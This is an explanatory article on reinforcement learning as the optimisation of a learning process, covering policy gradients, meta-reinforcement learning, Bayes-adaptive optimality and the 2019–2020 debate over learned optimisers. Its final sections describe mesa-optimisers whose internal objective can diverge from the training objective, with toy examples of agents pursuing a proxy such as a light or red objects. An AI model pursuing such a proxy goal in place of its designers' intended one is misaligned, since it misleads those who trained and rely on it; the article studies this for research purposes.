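# Reinforcement learning as the optimisation of a learning process

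## What reinforcement learning changes, and the two-level account

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. After the system acts, it receives a number called the reward, which a training algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that came before. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go, robots that walk over difficult ground and controllers for stratospheric balloons. Companies also use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

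The usual description of reinforcement learning is that it produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Since about 2016, it has also become common in research to say that the system being trained is often itself a learner, so that learning happens at two levels. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to get good at unfamiliar tasks quickly, and described their approach this way: "we view the learning process of the agent itself as an objective". People who talk about two levels can mean quite different things, some much easier to establish than others, and telling them apart requires defining the basic terms first.

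### Agent, policy, reward, return

The agent is the system that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and earns a reward, which may be zero. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability for each available action based on what the agent has observed. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, written θ. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game or one conversation.

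The return adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the size of the effect: with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and as 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ at 0, nothing after the immediate reward counts at all. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the weights that make the expected return as large as possible:

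$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

The standard small example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know these probabilities. Each episode is a single pull, so the return is the reward from that pull. A simple policy has one weight, θ, and the agent pulls left with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)), which is one half when θ is zero.

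### What one update does

Many training algorithms, including those in use on language models, build on the policy gradient. Leaving discounting aside, it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here π_θ(a_t|s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, in situation s_t, and G_t is the return from that step onward. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely next time, and the return sets how large the change is. REINFORCE, an algorithm Williams published in 1992, runs an episode, computes the sum, takes a small step along it and repeats, so that actions that preceded a high return become more likely.

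Suppose the slot-machine agent starts with θ at zero and a step size of 1. If it pulls left and wins, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of pulling left goes from 0.50 to 0.62. If it pulls left and loses, the return is zero and nothing changes. When rewards are never negative, the bare formula never directly lowers an action's probability, and a poor action becomes less likely only because other actions become more likely. This adds a small qualification to the usual summary, given in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), that the update raises the log-probability of actions with high returns and lowers that of actions with low ones.

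Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the average return, from G. With a baseline of 0.5, a win on the left lever moves its probability to 0.56 and a loss moves it to 0.44. Murphy shows that such a baseline does not change the average update and mainly reduces noise. In the example, the average first step is 0.1 with or without the baseline.

After enough pulls, this policy chooses the left lever nearly every time. If someone then switches off the updates and swaps the levers, the agent will keep pulling left indefinitely, because its policy doesn't receive the reward as an input. The reward only scaled the changes to the weight during training. All of the learning happened in the training algorithm, which left the policy with a fixed preference for left.

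### A fixed rule that learns

The set-up can be changed so that each lever gets a new payout probability before each run, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent pulls the same machine several times. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used this as their simplest test in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, with 100 pulls per machine. No setting of the single weight helps any more, because a policy that cannot remember its last pull averages 0.5 per pull whichever levers it chooses.

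The network can do better if its inputs also include the lever it pulled last and the reward that followed. On a machine that allows only two pulls, it could follow the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss". A win on the first pull raises the expected payout of that lever to 2/3. After a loss, the untried lever still has an expected payout of 1/2. Each case comes up half the time, so the second pull pays off with probability 7/12, or about 0.58. The gain is small with two pulls but can be larger with a hundred.

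The weights do not change while this rule runs. The rule is as fixed as the habit of pulling left, but it lets the agent use the results of its earlier actions to improve its later behaviour. Policy gradient training can strengthen such a rule in the same way as it strengthens any other behaviour that precedes reward.

Papers in this literature use different words for the whole period spent on one task, which causes confusion. Wang and colleagues call all the pulls on one machine an "episode". Duan and colleagues call the whole period on a task a "trial", which can contain several episodes. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) also uses "lifetime" for this period. Lifetime is the clearest of these words, and it leaves "episode" with its ordinary meaning of one run within a lifetime.

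### Three claims under one phrase

Beck and colleagues give the standard names for the two levels. The outer loop is the slow process that changes a learner across many tasks or lifetimes, and the inner loop is the fast process by which that learner adapts within one of them. The claim that reinforcement learning "optimises the learning process" can then mean any of the following.

| Claim | What the outer loop changes | What happens in the inner loop | Where the inner loop keeps what it learns |
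|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: training produces a policy, which may or may not learn | The policy's weights | Possibly nothing | No inner store needed; training's results sit in the weights |
| Learned learner: training produces a policy that learns within a lifetime | The policy's weights, usually across many tasks | The policy adapts while its weights stay fixed | Activations, or text that the model reads back |
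| Tuned algorithm: a further process improves the reinforcement learning algorithm or its reward | Settings of the algorithm, or the reward it trains on | Ordinary reinforcement learning | The policy's weights |

The plain claim is true of any successful run of reinforcement learning, including training the slot-machine agent with one weight, and it does not imply a second level.

The learned-learner claim is a stronger claim about what training produces. Duan and colleagues built their agent from a recurrent network, which carries internal values, called activations, from each step to the next. The network received its own past actions and rewards along with its observations. Its activations carried over between episodes of the same task and were reset when a new task began. In their account, the weights hold the learning algorithm, and the activations hold the information it has gathered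 so far about the current task. Training an agent across many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones is called meta-reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues stress that the fast procedure need not resemble the slow one that produced it, and can have its own effective learning rate and way of exploring. In the slot-machine example, REINFORCE changes a probability in small steps, while the rule it might find switches levers after a single loss.

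A language model can also keep what it learns in the text it is working from. It produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. If that text includes a failed attempt and an error message, they can change the next attempt without changing the weights. In-context learning is the general name for a network adapting to what it has observed while its weights stay the same, so the term also covers the recurrent network.

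Where the information is stored affects how long it lasts. A change in the weights outlasts the task and affects everything the network does afterwards. Activations last until someone resets them. Text lasts as long as it remains in the model's input, though a person can read, edit or save it more easily than activations. This difference suggests a frozen-weights test, in which an experimenter switches off weight updates, gives the agent a new task and checks whether it still improves. An agent that keeps its learning in activations or text can pass this test, unlike the one-weight slot-machine agent.

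Under the tuned-algorithm claim, ordinary reinforcement learning, including its weight updates, is the inner loop, and an outer loop adjusts how it works. *Meta-Policy Gradients*, a survey of such methods, describes a typical cycle. The agent first updates its weights on some experience, using the current settings. It then gathers new experience with the updated policy, and the outer loop estimates how a slightly different setting would have changed the result. The setting might be the discount factor, an extra reward for the agent to train on, or the whole formula from which the inner loop computes its updates. Researchers have even used this approach to discover new learning rules by machine. The agent's weights store what the inner loop learns about its task, and the outer loop's results are stored in the settings, which may be a couple of numbers or a second network.

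### One network, two descriptions

The plain claim and the learned-learner claim are compatible because they describe the same system. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) describes a recurrent network trained across many tasks as a learned reinforcement learning algorithm that runs in the network's activations. It also describes the training as ordinary reinforcement learning in an environment where one fact is hidden, which is the task currently running. Beck and colleagues make the same point more generally, observing that the inner loop and the policy it steers can be treated as a single policy whose actions depend on its whole history.

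So we cannot tell from the training code which description is apt, because both fit the same run. The learned-learner claim adds a statement about behaviour, that the policy will improve at a new task as it gains experience of that task. This can be true of one network and false of another trained with the same algorithm.

Not every use of memory amounts to much learning. Murphy separates the agent's internal state, which changes with each observation, from the policy's weights, which a training algorithm may update more slowly. A robot that remembers the door it has just passed is updating its internal state, but few people would say it has learned a skill. Remembering which lever gives a reward is closer to the usual meaning of learning, and working out an efficient way to search an unfamiliar building is closer still. There is no sharp line between these cases, which is worth remembering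 when reading claims that a policy "learns".

### The two-level objective

The two-level account has a compact mathematical form. Let M be a task, drawn from a distribution p(M) over tasks. A robot cook, to borrow an example from Beck and colleagues, might train in many different kitchens so that it can find its way around a customer's kitchen later; each kitchen is a task. Let D be the data that the agent has gathered so far in M, and let f_θ be the inner loop, which turns the data into φ, the part of the agent that adapts. The outer loop chooses θ to maximise

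$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_h)\;\Big|\;f_\theta,\,M\Big]\Big],\qquad \phi=f_\theta(D)$$

The objective is to find the parameters θ that give the highest expected return, averaged over tasks, when the inner loop adapts to each task. H is the number of episodes in a lifetime, τ_h is episode h (counting from zero), and G(τ_h) is its return. K is the number of episodes at the start whose returns do not count, so the agent can use them to explore. If the inner loop does not use its data, φ never changes and the formula reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

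Two well-known methods fill in f_θ in contrasting ways. In RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, φ is the set of activations, and the network recomputes it at every step from its previous value and the latest observation, action and reward:

$$\phi_t=f_\theta(s_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1},\phi_{t-1})$$

K is zero, so every reward in the lifetime counts. In MAML, short for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, φ is the set of policy weights. The outer loop chooses only their starting values, φ₀ = θ, and the inner loop is a policy-gradient step of the familiar kind:

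$$\phi_1=\phi_0+\alpha\,\nabla_{\phi_0}\hat J(\phi_0)$$

The symbol α is a step size and Ĵ is the return estimated from the first batch of data. MAML fits the tuned-algorithm claim because a person wrote the inner learning rule and the outer loop tunes its starting point. According to Beck and colleagues, an agent trained by RL² can adapt from its first steps in a new task, but often performs poorly on tasks unlike those in training. They add that MAML has to wait for complete episodes before it updates, but its general-purpose inner rule can, under certain conditions, learn tasks from outside the training distribution.

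### Each level can have its own measure of success

Which of the claims we accept affects any discussion of what trained agents pursue. On the plain claim, the only measure of success that certainly exists is the return, which belongs to the training algorithm, and the policy may contain no measure at all. If there are two loops, each may have its own measure, and the two can differ.

With a tuned algorithm, the gap between the inner and outer measures is often deliberate. In one method that *Meta-Policy Gradients* covers, the inner loop trains on the ordinary reward plus an extra, learned one, and the outer loop scores the result without the extra. The discount factor can also create a gap. Suppose the inner loop trains with γ = 0.9, and the agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 ten steps later. Discounting shrinks the later reward to about 0.7, so training favours the immediate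 one. An outer loop that counts rewards in full would score the later one higher. Someone predicting what the agent will pursue needs the inner measure, and in these methods they can at least look it up.

Nobody specifies an inner measure for a learner that is itself learned. The outer loop scores only certain returns, which need not include every episode. If the first episode is unscored, a robot cook could spend it opening cupboards and cook nothing without lowering its score. Reward also has two roles. Wang and colleagues fed it both to the algorithm that tuned the weights and to the network as an input. Once training stops, reward affects behaviour only as an input. This does not settle whether such a network is a learned optimiser, meaning a system that itself searches for options that score high on an objective it represents. Researchers also dispute whether trained agents aim at reward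 at all.

The slot machine shows how the inner measure could differ from the reward. Suppose the machine flashes a light whenever it pays out, and the network receives both the light and the reward as inputs. One policy stays with a lever after a reward, and another does so after a flash. The two policies act identically throughout training and earn the same returns, so no policy-gradient update based on those returns favours one over the other. They would act differently only on a machine where the flashes no longer matched the payouts.

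## Mathematical results: when the best policy is a learning algorithm

Training across many tasks can produce a policy that learns, and mathematical results show when to expect this for some families of tasks. Suppose the agent starts out ignorant of something that stays fixed, and finding it out gains more reward than it loses. Then every policy with the highest expected return must change its behaviour in response to what it observes. A training algorithm that reaches the best policy for such a family has therefore produced a learner, even if nobody intended to build one. The argument starts from older work on agents that cannot observe everything that affects them.

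### Acting without seeing the whole state

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each action in each state. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. So an agent that can see the state gains nothing by remembering how it got there. There is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and, if time is limited, the number of steps left.

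In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent may not be able to determine the state from its current observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of a robot in a large office building, where one corridor junction can look much like another. A robot that reacts only to its current sensor readings has to treat all identical-looking places the same way.

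This restriction can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns, as Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved with an example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. The example has two states, which look identical to the agent, and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns R and moves the agent to the second state. In the second, B earns R and moves it back. In either state, the other action loses R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step, and one that chooses at random averages zero. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B, and after at most one mistake it earns R at every step. R can be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose by having no memory.

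The agent could keep its entire history, but there is a more compact option. A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

T is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation once the agent is in s′. The sum is the probability of being in s′ after the action, given the old belief. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

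Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that meets a wall stays put. At first the agent is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. It would probably have seen the goal if it had started in square 2, so it is unlikely to have started there. The probabilities that it is now in squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

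A policy that depends only on the belief can be optimal, because nothing else in the agent's past would improve its estimate of where it is. The model can also treat actions that gather information like any other action. Stopping to ask for directions delays the robot but improves its belief, and the best policy weighs both effects by expected reward.

### When the hidden fact is the task

The agent that alternates between A and B only keeps track of where it is, like the robot that remembers the last door it passed. *VariBAD* (2019), which introduced a method for training agents to maintain beliefs about their task, distinguishes this from cases where the hidden fact is constant and concerns how the environment works. Updating a belief about that kind of fact is much closer to learning in the everyday sense.

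In his doctoral dissertation, *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) studied the second case. He defined optimal learning as the behaviour that yields the highest expected total reward over the agent's entire time in an unknown environment. He called finding this behaviour "a sort of meta-problem", because a way of learning is optimal only relative to some distribution of environments the agent might meet.

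The construction treats the identity of the task, M, as a part of the state that the agent cannot see. The agent's belief b then gives a probability to each possible task, starting from the distribution p(M). Pairing the visible state with the belief gives what Duff called a hyperstate, (s, b). The expected reward for an action is its average over the tasks that are still possible:

$$R^+(s,b,a)=\sum_{M}b(M)\,R_M(s,a)$$

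Here R_M is the reward function of task M. Averaging the transition probabilities in the same way gives the chance of each next state, and Bayes' rule gives the next belief. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, called the Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which the agent sees the whole hyperstate. Its best policy is the Bayes-optimal policy for the unknown environment. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents this as an elegant solution to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, because one calculation covers both.

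A policy that is optimal in this sense generally can't be a function of the visible state alone. As *Knowledge is reward* (2021) explains, what the agent knows about its environment depends on past transitions, so two agents in the same visible state may have good reason to act differently. Once the agent's belief about its environment is part of the state, the policy needs no further history. Beck and colleagues add that if tasks differ in their rewards, the agent needs to observe the rewards it gets, because they are evidence about which task it is in. An agent in a standard partially observable problem doesn't need to observe them, because it already has the reward function.

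Here, a policy is optimal only relative to a prior. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes the solution as the best course of action for a Bayesian agent "with respect to its prior belief". For a trained agent, the distribution of training tasks, which the engineers chose, takes the place of the prior.

### Two arms, worked through

In a small hypothetical example, a machine has two arms. The safe arm pays 0.6 on every pull. The risky arm either pays 1 on every pull of an episode or pays 0 on every pull, with equal probability. The agent gets T pulls per episode and tries to maximise its total payoff.

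A policy that ignores its history gets an average reward of 0.5 from each pull of the risky arm and 0.6 from each pull of the safe arm. Its best strategy is therefore to pull the safe arm every time, for a total reward of 0.6T over T pulls.

Now let the policy try the risky arm once, stay with it if it pays and switch to the safe arm if it doesn't. The first pull is worth 0.5. Each later pull is worth 1 in half of the episodes and 0.6 in the other half, or 0.8 on average. The total is

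$$0.5+0.8\,(T-1)=0.8T-0.3$$

| Policy | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the safe arm | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Try the risky arm once, then stay or switch | 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Know from the start what the risky arm pays | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 |

With a single pull, exploring is worse than choosing the safe arm, because no later pull can use the information. With two or more pulls, exploring is better, and no policy that ignores its history can be optimal. The exploring agent still earns 0.3 less on average than an agent that already knows which arm is better, because half the time its first pull yields nothing when the safe arm would have yielded 0.6.

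To check that trying the risky arm immediately is the best policy of all, let V_n be the best expected total when n pulls remain and the risky arm is untried:

$$V_n=\max\{\,0.6+V_{n-1},\;\;0.5+0.8\,(n-1)\,\}$$

The first option is to pull the safe arm and decide again later, and the second is to try the risky arm now. Starting from V₁ = 0.6, V₂ is 1.3 and V₁₀ is 7.7. With ten pulls left, waiting one pull before trying the risky arm would lower the total to 7.5. Beck and colleagues note more generally that a longer horizon gives an agent more reason to explore, because it has more time to benefit from what it finds.

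Hidden tasks do not always make learning worthwhile. Suppose the risky arm is the good kind with probability p. At T = 10, trying it once earns 5.4 + 4.6p on average, which beats the safe arm's 6.0 only if p is above about 0.13. If good risky arms are rarer than that in training, the best policy is to pull the safe arm every time and learn nothing. For the best policy to be a learner, the differences between tasks have to change what the agent should do, and the expected gain from discovering them in the time available has to exceed the reward lost by exploring.

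### Training in place of calculation

Exact solutions to the Bayes-adaptive problem are rarely possible. The two-arm example has only three beliefs (untried, good and bad), but Duff notes that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Bandit problems are an exception. Duff and Barto point out in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that optimal bandit strategies are relatively efficient to compute with Gittins indices, scores that rank the arms.

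Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how ordinary training can approximate the same solution without anyone calculating a belief. They begin with prediction, where the argument is cleanest. Each training run picks a task M at random, hides its identity and generates a sequence of observations. A network with memory predicts each observation in turn, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is

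$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_M P(M\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid M,x_{<t})$$

where x_t is the next observation and x_{<t} stands for all the earlier ones. This is the Bayesian prediction: consult every possible task, and weight each one by its probability given the observations so far.

Coin tossing shows why training leads to Bayesian predictions. A network is trained to predict tosses, and each run uses a new coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among the runs that begin with a head, coins that favour heads are over-represented, and the second toss is a head in two thirds of them. Predicting any other probability after one head gives a higher average loss. The network therefore learns to predict 2/3, the same answer as Bayes' rule, just by matching frequencies in its training data. After h heads in t tosses, the correct probability that the next toss is a head is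 (h + 1)/(t + 2).

The trained network makes such predictions with its weights fixed. Ortega and colleagues describe the Bayesian update as "amortized", meaning that the network learned to perform it during training. For the coin, the network needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails, so a head followed by a tail can lead to the same internal state as a tail followed by a head. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its internal states. The pattern closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues later ran a fuller test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020).

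Action is harder than prediction because the agent's choices affect what data it sees, and the optimal policy needed to generate the right data is not known in advance. Ortega and colleagues therefore interleave two processes. The network learns to estimate the total future reward of each action given the history, while the policy shifts gradually from random choice towards the actions with the highest estimates. They say other methods, such as policy gradients, would also work. The procedure is meant to produce the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns 7.7 on the two-arm machine. But they offer the procedure as a template and do not prove that it reaches that policy, so the result for action is weaker than the one for prediction.

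The loss also affects which learning algorithm training produces. Ortega and colleagues describe a second template, in which the network learns to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task. On the two-arm machine, the expert pulls the risky arm in half of the episodes, so before it has any evidence the network pulls it with probability one half. Pulling the safe arm reveals nothing, so the probability is still one half on the next pull. This strategy is called Thompson sampling, and over ten pulls it averages about 7.5. It also learns from experience, but it explores a little late because the expert never needed to explore and so never demonstrated exploration.

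### What has to hold

The results depend on three assumptions, and each can fail even on a machine with two arms.

The network must be able to represent the best solution, which includes having enough memory. On the two-arm machine, it needs only one bit to record whether the risky arm has ever paid 0. Without that bit, the agent can do no better than 6.0. Other tasks require far more memory. Ortega and colleagues note that if no two histories call for the same behaviour, the number of distinct cases to learn grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

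We must also assume that training finds the best solution, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". A network might start out always pulling the safe arm. If it tries the risky arm once but returns to the safe arm whatever happens, its total falls from 6.0 to 5.9. Exploring raises the total only once the network responds to the result, and it can't learn to respond to results it never sees. Beck and colleagues report this circular difficulty in practice. They say that RL²-type agents can in principle learn Bayes-optimal behaviour, but may struggle where exploring takes many steps and looks quite different from exploiting.

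Finally, the test tasks have to come from the training distribution. The agent that learned to try the risky arm when half of such arms were good will still try it once when only 5% are good, because that was the right procedure for the training tasks. It will average 5.63 when it could have averaged 6.0. According to Ortega and colleagues, episodes longer than those in training also fall outside the guarantee, because the network may enter combinations of input and memory that did not occur in training.

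Ortega and colleagues argue that this can also happen with a single unbroken stream of data, without engineers deliberately assembling a collection of tasks. If an agent's memory can take only a finite number of states, at least one of them must recur endlessly. If the stream is cut at each recurrence, every piece begins with the agent in the same internal state, though the state of the data source may differ from piece to piece. To the agent, the pieces resemble samples from different tasks. Ortega and colleagues warn that it is hard to control what the agent learns to learn in this case. By this argument, a single stream can have the right form, but whether it produces a useful learner still depends on the earlier assumptions about memory and optimisation.

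### What optimal behaviour leaves open

If the assumptions hold, the mathematics determines how the agent will behave on tasks like those in training, but not how the network produces that behaviour. One network might store the probability that the risky arm is good, calculate the value of each option and choose the one with the higher value. Another might simply pull the risky arm unless it has ever paid 0. Both are Bayes-optimal on the two-arm machine and make the same choice on every pull. Ortega and colleagues write that trained systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. They also note that training runs from different random starting points can produce different internal state machines, often with more states than the task requires.

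The one-line rule doesn't search through options or represent an objective, so it is not a learned optimiser. Proving that the best policy must learn therefore doesn't prove that it contains a learned optimiser. Sceptics about learned optimisers have argued that partial observability already explains why such policies depend on their history.

The agent's aims are equally undetermined. Suppose the risky arm has a light, like the one on the earlier slot machine, that comes on exactly when the arm pays. In training, a policy that tries the risky arm and stays if the light comes on averages 7.7 over ten pulls. A policy that tries it and stays if it pays averages the same, so both are Bayes-optimal. The policy that follows the light doesn't need the reward as an input.

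Now reverse the light at test, so that it comes on only when the risky arm pays nothing. The policy that follows the payoff still averages 7.7. For the policy that follows the light there are two cases:

- If the risky arm is good, the first pull pays 1 but the light stays dark. The agent leaves for the safe arm and ends with 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4.
- If the risky arm is bad, the first pull pays 0 and the light comes on. The agent stays for the remaining nine pulls and ends with 0.

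The average is 3.2, well below the 6.0 of an agent that never learned. The agent still adapts to what it observes, but its pulls after the first average only 0.3 each, which is worse than the first.

Bayesian theory doesn't determine what the agent should do here if its prior is the training distribution. A dark light after a payout has probability zero under every task in that distribution, so the denominator in the belief update is zero and the new belief is undefined. The network's behaviour then depends on how it happens to generalise.

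Engineers could fix this particular machine by reversing the light in some training episodes. If they reversed it in 1% of episodes, only the policy that follows the payoff would be optimal. However, its advantage would be 4.5 in each reversed episode, or only 0.045 per episode overall, while its own total would vary between 10 and 5.4 depending on whether the risky arm is good. A training run of limited length could therefore still fail to find this policy.

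We could not tell what the agent was pursuing, even from the score of 3.2. It might be pursuing the light for its own sake, pursuing the payoff and using the light as a sign of it, or following a fixed rule without any aim. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to look inside the network or test it in further situations, such as one where the agent can switch on the light without pulling an arm.

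## Whether a policy that learns is a learned optimiser

A network that plays the two-arm machine perfectly may be calculating which arm is worth more, or it may be following a one-line rule. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) built a framework around this difference in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and argued that networks that calculate would bring their own safety problems. In 2020, people argued at length, partly about facts and partly about terminology, over whether the agents described so far are networks of that kind.

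### Two optimisers and two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent counts because it searches through settings of the weights, and a program that compares plans before acting counts too. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it does not count because its designer did the searching for a good shape and the cap does none.

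If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, there are two optimisers. In this framework, the training algorithm is the base optimiser and the network is a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Each has an objective. The base objective is whatever training selects for, usually the expected return in reinforcement learning. The mesa-objective is what the network uses to compare its own options. Programmers specify the base objective, but training finds the mesa-objective, which only has to have produced good results in training. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that separating these two objectives was one of the paper's main purposes.

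"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a maze task in which every door is red and the agent earns 1 for reaching a door. A network that plans routes to doors and a network that plans routes to red things earn the same reward. If the doors are blue and other objects are red, the first network goes to the doors and the second goes to the red objects. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of getting the base objective to match what the programmers want.

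We can describe almost anything as if it pursued an objective. A bottle cap, for instance, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say that whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works internally, and that its behaviour alone does not settle the question. They also admitted that nobody had a general, precise definition of an optimiser, and that researchers could not see enough of what happens inside networks to check most cases.

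A learned optimiser differs from a meta-optimiser, a system whose assigned task is to improve optimisation. An outer loop that tunes the settings of gradient descent is a meta-optimiser, so it belongs to the tuned-algorithm claim. Engineers build such a loop on purpose, one level above the base optimiser. A learned optimiser is one level below the base optimiser and could arise in training for any task where searching helps.

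RL²'s designers set out to obtain a learner, but that learner operates one level below the training algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues named RL² and the similar network of Wang and colleagues as the existing work that seemed closest to producing learned optimisers. But the designers of both systems had claimed to produce a learning procedure, which doesn't have to search as an optimiser does, and much of the later argument came from this difference.

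### When training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues offered a small model of why varied tasks might favour a network that searches. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, and the agent will meet N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can build a network that does x bits of searching in whatever situation it meets, at a cost of f(x) bits. It spreads the remaining bits over all N situations. The best choice is

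$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\Big[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\Big]$$

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With one situation, the best x is 0.5, so nearly all the optimisation comes directly from training. With ten situations, the best x is 5. Each situation then gets 7.5 bits from training and 5 from the network's own search, for a total of 12.5, compared with 10 without search. With twenty situations, the best x is 10, which uses all of P to build the network's search. Each situation then gets 10 bits, compared with 5 without search.

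Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and one of those assumptions fails for the slot machines. The two-pull agent could meet infinitely many machines, but they don't need different policies, because "stay after a win, switch after a loss" suits them all. Variety of this kind favours a compact rule for responding to evidence, which may involve no search.

Their second argument is about compression and applies even when the agent trains on a single maze. A list of turns gets longer as the maze does, while a general path-finding program stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions, it might therefore find a program that solves every maze. However, path-finding takes time whenever the agent runs it, so pressure for speed favours working out the answers during training and storing them.

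Training also has to be able to produce the search. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, but half of a search procedure may be useless, just as trying the risky arm was useless to the agent that ignored the result. Memory makes search easier to learn because the network can keep intermediate results. If engineers supply a search procedure, as they did in the best Go programs, the network gains less from learning its own.

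These considerations don't show how often learned optimisers will appear. Hubinger and colleagues expected them mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem could never be a learned optimiser. Critics later proposed counterexamples, including a circuit that simulates a searching agent.

### What fixed-weight learning is evidence of

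In 2020 Adam Scholl highlighted an interview with Matthew Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick described how a second learning algorithm emerged inside a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. He said that nobody had set out to build this algorithm, and that it needed only a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning and a series of similar tasks. The supporting paper, which Wang and colleagues published in 2018, compared such networks with the brain. Its networks kept improving after the researchers had fixed the weights, and Scholl took this as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce learned optimisers.

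Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was elementary theory. The best policy for a bandit with unknown payouts has to use past rewards, and reinforcement learning had found such a policy. Shah compared the network to a program that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is before moving the paddle, since both choose actions based on what they observe. He thought the bandit policy's ordinary use of observations looked like a discovery because researchers had long studied bandits and named various "learning algorithms" for them.

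Shah accepted that the behaviour could be called learning and that it took place in the activations, but he thought it was almost no evidence of internal search. To see why, suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a network trained on bandits searches internally and an 80% chance that it follows a simple rule. If either kind of network would pass a frozen-weights test 95% of the time, seeing it pass leaves the chance of search at 20%.

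The same test can change other beliefs. Someone who doubted that gradient descent would find any policy that explores and then uses the results should now doubt it less. That doubt was reasonable in general, because training can get stuck before exploration starts to increase reward. Shah allowed for it too, though he would have been surprised if anyone had expected training to fail on something as simple as a bandit. The experiment therefore gives evidence about whether training finds learners, but very little about how those learners work.

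Scholl answered that the researchers involved knew machine learning well and had still described the result as a separate algorithm. He cited the maze experiments by Duan and colleagues, and doubted that an agent could reliably find exits without doing something that deserves to be called search. He also cited an experiment that Wang and colleagues had designed to test whether the inner procedure looked ahead using a model of its task. The results suggested that it did. Shah replied that if "search" is defined this broadly, any generally intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning is a learned optimiser by definition, so no experiment could make the claim more or less likely.

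The maze example mixes two senses of "search". An agent that walks along corridors until it finds the exit is searching the maze, but it may not be searching through plans. A person can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing routes. The look-ahead experiment is better evidence, because it tests whether choices reflect knowledge of where actions lead. But in a small task, a network could learn which choice look-ahead would recommend after each history without ever looking ahead itself. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the network on a less familiar task or examining its internals, as some later experiments on planning do.

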